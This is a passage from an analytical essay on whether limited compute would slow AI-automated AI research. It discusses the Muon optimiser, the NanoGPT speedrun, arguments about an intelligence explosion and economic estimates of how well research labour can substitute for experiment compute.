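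It is less clear how much of the progress carries over to larger models. Jordan admits some of the tricks probably won't, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. In October 2024 he applied the current recipe to a model with 1.5 billion weights, which matched the largest GPT-2 for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program. That is a 2.5-fold saving, while on the small model the same recipe was about 3.5 times as fast as the original. The comparison is rough because the two tests measure performance differently, but most of the gain remained in a model twelve times the size.

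### Muon, from seconds to a trillion weights

The contest's best-known product is Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule that turns the derivatives from backpropagation into changes to the weights. The usual optimiser, AdamW, handles each weight separately and adapts the size of its change to how large that weight's derivatives have recently been. Muon works on a layer's whole table of weights at once.

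A table of proposed changes is often dominated by a few patterns that affect many weights together, while weaker patterns that may also be useful hardly get a chance. Muon makes them all about equally strong. It first scales the table so that no pattern has a strength above 1, then repeatedly applies a formula that turns a strength s into

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

Over five rounds, a pattern with a strength of 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and then 0.71. One that starts near 1 also ends at about 0.7. The computer doesn't need to find the patterns, because multiplying the table by itself in the right way changes all their strengths together. GPUs do these multiplications very quickly, and Jordan, Jin and colleagues put the extra running time at under 3% in *Muon* (2024).

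The formula belongs to a family of methods that goes back to a 1933 paper by Günther Schulz. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested this kind of calculation for training networks in 2024, and Jordan worked out the details through experiments in another speedrun, on CIFAR-10. Muon cut that speedrun's record from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 on a single A100 GPU. The chip's peak speed limits a 2.6-second run to 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which AlexNet's cards could have done in about 14 minutes, so hardware fast enough to discover Muon was on sale more than a decade before its discovery.

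In October 2024, Muon cut the NanoGPT record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Less than a year later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's. GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model, was also trained with Muon. A catalogue like Barnett's would include the original experiments, which cost almost nothing, but could easily omit what Moonshot spent on making the method work at that size.

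### When an advantage shrinks with scale

Other optimisers looked good in small runs but later proved disappointing. In 2025 *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, by Wen, Hall and colleagues, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. Earlier papers had claimed that such optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that those papers had used poor settings for AdamW, and found that changing just one setting, the size of the adjustments, made a common version of AdamW up to twice as fast.

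So they tuned every optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that clearly lowered the error, until no change helped. They then measured how many tokens AdamW would need to match each rival. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million weights, and at 1.2 billion weights Muon and a related optimiser, SOAP, were only about 1.1 times as fast. From these results they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

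A laboratory that trusted this forecast might have dropped Muon. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the shrinking advantage. The best settings change as a network gets wider and deeper, and the changes differ for each optimiser. Muon and SOAP stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights when the settings were adjusted by the right rules, but their advantage quickly disappeared under the wrong ones.

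Small mistakes in the settings matter so much because error falls very slowly as compute grows. If error is proportional to C^(−0.05), reducing it by 2% takes about 2% / 0.05 = 40% more compute. An optimiser that is really 1.4 times as fast can therefore lose its advantage if its settings raise error by 2%. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW.

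Larger experiments have since favoured Muon. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models at NVIDIA with up to 72 billion weights on trillions of tokens, and both Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. The forecast for 7 billion weights now looks too pessimistic, although NVIDIA used much more text per weight, and Wen and colleagues had also found larger gains with more text. The new optimisers also still worked well when the computer processed up to 100 million tokens before each change to the weights, while AdamW got worse. A contest on eight GPUs could hardly reveal this advantage, which matters to large laboratories because such big batches let more chips work at the same time.

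Small runs were enough to find Muon, but not to show whether it was worth using in a large model. Answering that question took better theory about the settings and a series of larger runs, and for a while careful researchers disagreed.

### Sutskever's argument from modest hardware

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, used this history to argue that research does not need the largest computers. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released on 25 November 2025, he accepted that computing power was the bottleneck in the 1990s, when people with good ideas could only run demonstrations too small to convince anyone. He argued that computing power has since grown so much that researchers may not need much more of it to prove an idea. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he compared to about two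 GPUs of 2025. He added that OpenAI's work on o1 was not the most compute-heavy project in the world either. He still thought more compute helps a company build the best possible system, especially when everyone uses the same methods.

If anything, his comparison is cautious. Going by the speed Vaswani and colleagues give for their chips, 64 of them together have less than a sixth of the peak speed of one Rubin GPU, though the Rubin figure is for lower-precision arithmetic.

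Hardware that looks modest today was sometimes close to the best available at the time. AlexNet's training run, for example, was among the largest published by 2012. This applies less to the transformer, introduced in 2017, because rival translation systems used up to 50 times as much compute, and AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, used more than 10,000 times as much.

Barnett's trend also supports Sutskever on this point. The compute used in experiments that introduced new methods grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the training compute of notable models grew 4.7-fold. Relative to those models, the experiments therefore shrank by almost half each year.

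Patel raised a different objection. He said the transformer did not become famous immediately, and that people adopted it and built on it because it kept working with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever now runs, would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer without its rivals' computing power. Sutskever replied that the company had raised $3 billion and had more compute for research than people might expect, because other companies use much of theirs to serve customers. Patel pointed to public estimates that a company like OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever did not say how his company would choose among the 50 ideas, but answered that larger companies divide their compute among many more projects and that his own had enough to show whether its approach was right.

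## The argument from these cases to automated AI research

If AI systems do the work of AI researchers, they may build better systems, which then do the research faster still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and its extreme form, in which AI quickly goes far beyond human ability, is called an intelligence explosion. The history of ideas that waited for hardware supports an argument that computing power will hold the loop back:

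1. Good ideas have usually existed before anyone could test them, so ideas are not what research lacks.
2. Automation multiplies research labour much faster than chip makers can multiply chips.
3. The ideas that matter most show their value only in large training runs.
4. Extra labour cannot replace those runs.

If all four are true, progress will stay tied to compute. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the blog Interconnects AI, defended that conclusion in *State of play of AI progress* (2025), arguing that progress was "too correlated with increased compute" to sustain itself. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI now helps to improve AI but still doesn't expect a fast takeoff.

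History and measurements can test the first three premises. Testing the fourth requires an economic model of how labour and compute combine, although a thought experiment gives some idea of how much depends on it.

### Ideas that history leaves out

Backpropagation, convolutional networks, reinforcement learning and transformers are famous because they succeeded. Historians rarely mention ideas that failed once computers were fast enough to test them, and they have little reason to mention hardware when an idea worked immediately.

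Suppose researchers in 1990 had 1,000 untested ideas, of which 20 would work on the computers of 2015. Nobody in 1990 knew which 20, so researchers would have had to test about 50 ideas for each success. Twenty-five years later, textbooks describe those 20 as ahead of their time, and a reader might wrongly conclude that researchers in 1990 already had what they needed.

The forgotten ideas include Boltzmann machines, which looked promising enough for somebody to build a chip for them before backpropagation overtook them. They also include several optimisers that seemed up to twice as fast as AdamW but lost most of their lead when other researchers tuned AdamW properly. Good starting weights and Muon did not have to wait for hardware, because they would have run on machines much older than the ideas themselves.

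The four famous cases fit the premise only partly. Backpropagation waited for hardware mainly after 1986, reinforcement learning mastered backgammon on ordinary computers, and translation researchers already had more computing power than the transformer needed when it arrived. The cases can show that waiting happens and how it works, but not that it is usual. Even if all four had waited and been drawn at random from all important ideas, they would be weak evidence of how common waiting is. If 47% of ideas waited, four random ones would all have waited about one time in twenty.

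Hardware good enough for the transformer may even have existed before the idea did. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that somebody could have invented it two years earlier. That would have been 2015, before layer normalisation was published, so the inventors would have had to discover that too or do without it. Still, if Douglas is roughly right, more research labour in 2015 would have produced the transformer sooner on the chips of the time.

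All four cases are also learning algorithms, and a history of machine learning told through famous algorithms leaves out most of the work on data, which produced much of the recent progress. Patel (2026) funded a study that compared public text collections and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and reports in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gain from data came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text.

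The argument could rest on a weaker premise, that laboratories today have more ideas than they can test. Douglas supported this premise in an earlier interview with Patel, saying that many researchers have long lists of ideas and that the difficulty is choosing among them with imperfect information. But if most of the ideas on a list are bad, better judgement about which to test can help a lot. If one tested idea in 50 works and better researchers raise that to one in 10, the same computers produce five times as many successes.

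### Labour against chips

Until recently, labour and chips grew at similar rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, while the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year.

Automation can change that balance abruptly, because a company can run more copies of an AI system without hiring anyone. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The world's computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, which is only 1.8-fold in six months.

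Useful labour can grow much more slowly than the computing used by coding agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. He takes this as a sign of steeply diminishing returns to AI activity. We would also expect this pattern if the agents had plenty of experiments ready but too few chips to run them on. We cannot tell from these two figures alone which explanation is right.

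So far, AI has also mostly added labour for carrying out research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

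Laboratories have little spare research compute to give the agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product. Later estimates are similar for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models. Giving up final runs would increase the compute for experiments by only about a ninth. These are shares of compute, not of money, and outsiders know little about what the experiments are.

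The split also limits how many large tests a laboratory can run. If experiments get nine times as much compute as final runs, the laboratory can repeat everything it trains for release at most nine times, or run 900 tests at a hundredth of that size. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards could have trained AlexNet about 65 times in a year. A leading laboratory today can therefore run fewer full-size tests than a student could in 2012, and faster chips will not change this as long as the final runs grow with them.

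A company willing to lose revenue could move many chips from serving customers to research. Lambert's 2025 essay notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 of its 400,000 GPUs. A company can also outbid its rivals for chips. According to *Dylan Patel* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel's interview with a chip-industry analyst, Anthropic and OpenAI are on track to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years. But going from a tenth of the world's chips to half of them would give a company a one-time, fivefold increase.

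The premise about labour and chips is therefore fairly safe, at least for the quantity of labour. People who expect very fast progress accept it too. *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a company that uses a fifth of its compute to run 200,000 AI researchers at 40 times human speed. According to a reader's summary below *State of play of AI progress*, these researchers are equivalent to about 8 million people but speed up research only about 25 times.

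### When better algorithms need bigger runs

The premise about large runs makes the biggest difference to the forecast. Most models of AI progress assume that

capability = A × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Doubling either one doubles capability, so a company with a fixed number of chips can keep improving its models as long as it finds better algorithms. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues set beside this an extreme alternative:

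capability = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and after that they have no effect until the company has more compute.

Suppose a company starts with A and T both at 100, in arbitrary units. In a year, its training compute grows fourfold and its human researchers triple A, both close to recent rates. Automated researchers would instead multiply A by 100.

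| Situation | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After a year with human researchers | 300 | 400 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| After a year with automated researchers | 10,000 | 400 | 4,000,000 | 160,000 |
| Automated researchers, no new compute | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Automation raises the gain from 12-fold to 400-fold under the usual formula, but only to 16-fold under the alternative, where it adds nothing without new compute. The surplus of good algorithms would still be useful. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, T would take another 2.3 years to catch up with A, and capability would grow 16-fold a year during that time even if research stopped.

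Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers does not conclusively refute the usual formula, although Cunningham and colleagues consider that it does. The comparison relied on a single LSTM design and extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. The measured effect is also much milder than in the extreme formula. According to the fitted curves, making a run ten times as large multiplies a transformer's advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4, whereas in the extreme formula it makes good algorithms ten times as valuable once they are plentiful.

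Cunningham and colleagues also raise an objection to their own model: researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Nobody had a reason to look for a design that needed far more compute than anyone would ever own, or a way to test one. Similarly, researchers who expected no more compute would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, because shortages direct what people try to invent. An AI system told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would have the same incentive, so rapid self-improvement might still be possible.

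The NanoGPT speedrun shows that people can make large gains when they concentrate on one small model size. Participants cut the training time 31-fold in under two years, though mostly by applying existing techniques. It is harder to know how far such a search could go before small runs yielded few further gains.

Some abilities can't be studied in a small model. Reinforcement learning on competition mathematics needs a model that sometimes gets the answer right, and a model the size of GPT-2 would probably fail every attempt. Researchers could have run thousands of experiments at that size without learning that the method works. The reply is therefore stronger for improvements that reduce the compute needed for training than for those that depend on what the model can already do.

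A company could also choose a smaller final training run. If it aimed for 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁷, it could run ten times as many full-size tests on the same chips. Its model would be weaker at first, but if research then went much faster, the company might soon make up the difference. A company with automated researchers would have much more reason to make that trade than one with a few thousand human researchers.

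On the other side, Douglas says changes that help in small runs can hurt in large ones, and researchers never know for certain whether a trend will continue. This can't be true of most good ideas, because experiments on small models helped produce today's large ones. Residual connections, the transformer and Muon all started in runs that were tiny by current standards. The premise is true of some important improvements, but nobody has shown that it is true of most.

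### What has changed since the old cases

Researchers in the 1990s had long waits partly because computers improved slowly. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes 20 years. At 3.3-fold a year, it takes less than six years, so most waits would now last months or a few years. That growth can continue only as long as companies can pay for the chips and find electricity and sites for them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. Even a short wait would matter for automated researchers, since at 50 times human speed they could do 50 years of human work while the company waits a year for chips.

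In 1997 the fastest computer in the world belonged to a government laboratory, and neural network researchers were scattered across universities with a few workstations each. Today the companies that develop new methods also own many of the largest clusters, so they can move an idea from a small test to a large one without waiting until a student can afford the hardware. In terms of the four dates, the first impressive demonstration and the years of repeated testing can now happen in the same place at almost the same time.

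Some of the old delays also happened because few researchers would spend time on methods they thought were a dead end. Cheap automated labour could reduce this neglect, because a company can have an agent try an unfashionable idea without asking a person to risk a year on it. This only helps if the idea shows some promise in a run the company is willing to fund.

Scaling laws also make researchers less likely to miss a good idea when they test it only at small scale, as someone testing the transformer on a 1998 PC could have missed most of its advantage. Some of the runs used to fit the scaling law still have to be large enough to show the difference.

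These changes all make past cases a worse guide to how long an idea will have to wait to be tested, but they do less to weaken the claim that somebody eventually has to pay for a large run.

### A sceptic's case, and a reply from mathematics

One can doubt an intelligence explosion without believing that large runs are the problem. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress much faster than almost any other technology, but not to explode.

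His diagram of the loop uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which a strength of 1 means that progress continues at a steady rate without more people or chips. Progress accelerates above 1 and slows down below it. They calculate that the loop reaches a strength of 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, makes research 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded.

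That leaves the loop too weak by a factor of about 1.8, much less than Naam's five to ten. That factor depends heavily on how much we believe people's estimates of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains come to 2% to 4% per point, which would make the loop too weak by a factor of about four to seven. Naam's figure is therefore reasonable if the more modest reports are closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues add that the effect of each point is probably growing.

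*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) lists Naam's other reasons. AI can still automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no acceleration yet, but METR has since attributed a recent speedup at Anthropic mostly to AI. Naam's account includes diminishing returns on several things besides compute, so he could be right even if most good ideas show their value in small runs. He admits he may be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

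Dwarkesh Patel expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He bases this largely on mathematics, where AI once failed at school competitions and has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research suits such systems even better, because laboratories want methods that measurably work and care little about theory. A program can measure a model's error on unseen text as objectively as it can check a proof.

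But the two kinds of checking can take very different amounts of computation. A computer can usually check a proof in far less time than it takes to find one, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and quickly discard the failures. Checking a new training method requires training a model. If a small model is enough, AI research is much like mathematics and Patel's comparison holds, but if the test needs a large model, trying a thousand methods takes a thousand large training runs.

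### Three imaginary companies

To think about the last premise, that extra labour cannot replace large runs, it helps to imagine three AI companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labour.

| | Slow company | Ordinary company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | the median at today's leading laboratories | similar to today's leading laboratories after fast hiring | the level of the world's 100 best |
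| H100 GPUs | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | about 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The automated company represents a real one that runs 200,000 AI researchers at 50 times human speed for a year, so each does 50 years of work. Most people would expect the slow company to get very little done in its week. A reasonable guess is that the ordinary company could match it in a tenth of a year or less. If so, labour matters a great deal even when compute stays the same. The jump in labour from the ordinary company to the automated one is at least as big as the jump from the slow company to the ordinary one, so anyone who accepts the guess needs a reason to expect the second jump to help much less. If it helps equally, automation makes the search for better algorithms at least ten times as fast.

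The claim that we happen to be at the point where more labour stops helping needs an independent measure of how much labour is enough. Imagine aliens who have our computers but think 50 times more slowly than we do. Our present laboratories would be to them what the automated company is to us. They could also claim that more labour would not help, and they would be wrong, because our extra speed is clearly useful. Without such a measure, we cannot know that we are any different from them.

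But the slow company may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with labour. It has 625,000 GPUs per employee, and nobody today knows how to use that many. Normal training runs take longer than a week, so it could not finish one. If companies had always worked this way, they would have developed faster parallel training and automated most of their experiments. The slow company would then do better, though it is hard to say how much.

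In a fairer version, the slow company has 200,000 GPUs that run for 50 years, and its 800 employees come in for one four-hour session a year. They still work about 200 hours each, but they can study the previous year's results before starting new experiments. This company would surely achieve more than the one that has a week. Part of the original gap therefore comes from how many rounds of experiments each company can run, and automated researchers cannot increase that number if they must wait for a long run to finish before starting the next round.

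Large teams also duplicate work. A thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. A harsh estimate from software engineering is that the value of extra workers grows as their number to the power of 0.4, so 50 times as many researchers would produce only about 5 times as much. The automated researchers would still be 50 times as fast and more skilled. Naam is more pessimistic about the benefit of numbers alone, because in current experiments adding agents helps solve many problems sooner but does much less to make harder problems solvable.

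The most serious objection is that experiments may limit the second jump in labour more than the first. The ordinary company may have enough people to plan every large run it has the compute for, while the slow one does not. If progress depends on the number of runs close to full size, the first jump helps a lot, but the second helps only until the company has chosen the best possible set of runs. We can't settle this from the growth in computing power since 2012, because final runs grew along with experiments, and the number of near-full-size tests per laboratory may hardly have changed. To find out how close laboratories are to that limit, we need to estimate how far labour and compute can substitute for each other.

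## Whether more research labour can replace experiments

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot. Butter and margarine are substitutes in a cake, but flour and an oven are complements, because extra flour can't make up for the lack of an oven. If research labour and experiment compute are strong complements, a company with millions of automated researchers will soon run out of useful work for most of them unless it gets more chips.

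### A formula with a ceiling

Economists describe such relationships with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. Most of the debate about AI research uses the constant-elasticity version:

Y = (a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is research labour and E is experiment compute, each measured as a multiple of today's level. Starting from today's levels, 1% more labour makes progress a% faster and 1% more compute makes it (1 − a)% faster, where a is a number between 0 and 1.

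The number ρ (rho) sets how well the inputs can replace each other. At ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum, and labour and compute are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes L^a × E^(1 − a), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. When ρ is far below 0, Y is close to the smaller of L and E, so extra labour adds almost nothing to Y without extra compute.

Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L rises. With ρ = −0.2, it is 0.25 for a thousand times the labour and 0.06 for a million times. As labour grows without limit, the labour term disappears and leaves

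ceiling = (1 − a)^(1/ρ).

With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited number of researchers could make progress only 0.5^(−5) = 32 times as fast as today. The table gives the speed-up for other values of ρ, again with a = 0.5 and compute fixed.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
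| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The ceiling also depends heavily on a. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. They also show that if a company minimises its costs, each input's share of spending equals its effect on output. Together, these suggest that a is about a third, which lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6.

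### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Researchers at Epoch AI took ρ = −0.4 from a 2014 study of American manufacturing, which puts the ceiling just under 6. Estimates for various parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings of about 2 to 100. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates are weak evidence about AI research.

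One reason is that the estimates come from studies in which the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour by thousands. Over a twofold range, the candidate values of ρ are almost impossible to tell apart. With a = 0.5, doubling labour speeds up progress by 41% if ρ is 0, 40% if it is −0.2 and 38% if it is −0.4.

The studies also count workers without measuring how clever or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was that it would progress six times as fast.

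Estimates of ρ also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms cannot make good use of a sudden influx of workers, but eventually invent ways to use them well. This may take a factory years, but Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. Enough of them could in principle do an experiment's arithmetic themselves, but this would not help in practice because they also run on chips and would use far more computation than the experiment.

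Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. A ceiling of 6 means that trillions of the best possible researchers, using all of today's chips, could not improve algorithms seven times as fast as people do now. After talking to AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, he rejects ceilings below 10 and doubts those below 30, so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This estimate rests on his judgement, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

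Finally, he argues that progress needs only one route that avoids large experiments. Researchers might improve the software that lets a model use tools, or have models generate better training data. The formula's ceiling would then apply only to the routes that need a lot of compute.

Davidson concludes that compute probably won't hold back the early stages of an intelligence explosion, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown enormously. But with a thousand times the labour, the speed-up is already about three times as large for ρ = 0 (32) as for ρ = −0.2 (10). He puts the chance of an explosion despite compute limits at 10% to 40%. He defines an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra compute.

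### Compute or large experiments

So far, E has meant raw compute, but Davidson points out that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. Neither input is fixed, so the ceiling rises as research advances. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* similarly objects that the formula describes a single period and leaves out how accumulated ideas make later research more productive.

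A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, such as tests with 1% of a final run's compute. Better algorithms don't let a company run more of these tests if it also uses the algorithms to train a stronger final model, because each test still needs the same share of the final run's compute. The company could run more tests for a while by keeping its models at a fixed level of ability and training them with less and less compute.

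Davidson answers that the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips over the past decade, so the world can now run fewer such experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. But individual companies may have kept running as many as before, because their spending on experiments grew along with their final runs.

If E is raw compute, a strongly negative ρ is hard to reconcile with history. Experiment compute has grown roughly 100-million-fold since AlexNet, while labour has grown perhaps a thousandfold. If ρ is −0.4 and both inputs matter equally today, compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 1%. That seems wrong, because three people in Toronto changed the field that year. The same formula implies that compute's share of company budgets should have shrunk as compute got cheaper, but it has remained one of their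 main expenses.

Both objections are much weaker if E is the number of large experiments, because that number has changed much less. Under that definition, companies have to buy far more compute just to keep E constant.

Compute could also limit progress in a way that the constant-elasticity formula cannot express. The formula is symmetric: when ρ is negative, a shortage of labour imposes a ceiling just as a shortage of compute does. But perhaps a company can always use more compute, if only to run the same tests at a larger size, while more labour can only improve how well it uses the compute it has. In that case

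pace = f(E) × m(L),

where f keeps rising with compute and m rises with labour to a fixed maximum. If m is 1 today and its maximum is 10, extra labour can never speed up progress more than tenfold, however much compute the company owns.

This version oddly implies that if labour and compute keep growing together, extra labour eventually becomes worthless. That might be true if there is a limit to how well anyone can design an experiment, and if tests a billionth the size of the final run teach researchers nothing. Nobody has measured the maximum of m.

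Research also has limits other than chips. In the formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the pace may rise by less than this, because extra teams may repeat each other's work.

### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to try to estimate how well research labour can substitute for experiments using data from AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

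They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will choose its inputs so that

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line that best fits the data is therefore an estimate of σ.

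Suppose the price of compute halves and wages stay the same. If σ is 2, the company uses four times as much compute per employee, so its spending on compute doubles relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute falls relative to wages.

In the data, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by using far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes research labour and compute strong substitutes. The corresponding ρ is about 0.6, so adding labour would keep raising research output without limit even if compute stayed fixed.

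The second estimate uses the number of near-frontier experiments instead of compute. This number is a company's research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. As models grew, the price of such experiments rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on them, as they would if labour could not replace the experiments. This estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour brings no progress without more near-frontier experiments.

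Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with parts of the data and with other methods:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for outside influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

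The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which would make labour and raw compute weak complements. The practical difference is small, because 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 and a ceiling of over 300. Choosing raw compute or large experiments as the input changes the estimate far more than any of these checks.

Whitfill and Wu's weakest data are on research compute. They relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data, and the second estimate can only reflect how headcounts changed with prices after adjusting for training compute. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

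They treat the result as inconclusive for other reasons too. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and four companies are a small sample. Growth in training runs explains much of the variation, and something else, such as better research tools, could have raised both wages and the use of compute. They also do not know which version is right. Adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input, and this is one point in favour of the second version.

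The data also cannot show what happens when researchers become much faster or more capable, because the companies could not hire such people. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still called the findings inconclusive. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise describes the argument for a compute bottleneck as suggestive and the evidence as shaky.

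### Slowing down without a ceiling

A shortage of compute could prevent an intelligence explosion even if ρ is 0 and progress has no ceiling. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the return to research effort. A return of 1 means software efficiency doubles whenever research effort doubles. If the return is above 1, fully automated research would accelerate unless something else held it back. The central estimates for three areas of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9, but they are very uncertain.

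If compute is fixed and labour accounts for only a third of research effort, extra labour has a third of that effect. Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates then fall below 1, so progress would gradually slow. Davidson, who gives labour half the weight, thinks the returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion when ρ is 0. They therefore disagree partly about this weight, a, which gets less attention than ρ.

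Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that an explosion from software alone is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as final runs grow, but they do not know whether experiments do. Other forecasts leave this problem out. Tadepalli (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026) found a software-driven explosion in 49% of simulations, but his model explicitly excludes shortages of compute for experiments and training. His figure is best read as the chance of an explosion if those shortages do not prevent it.

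### Getting more from each experiment

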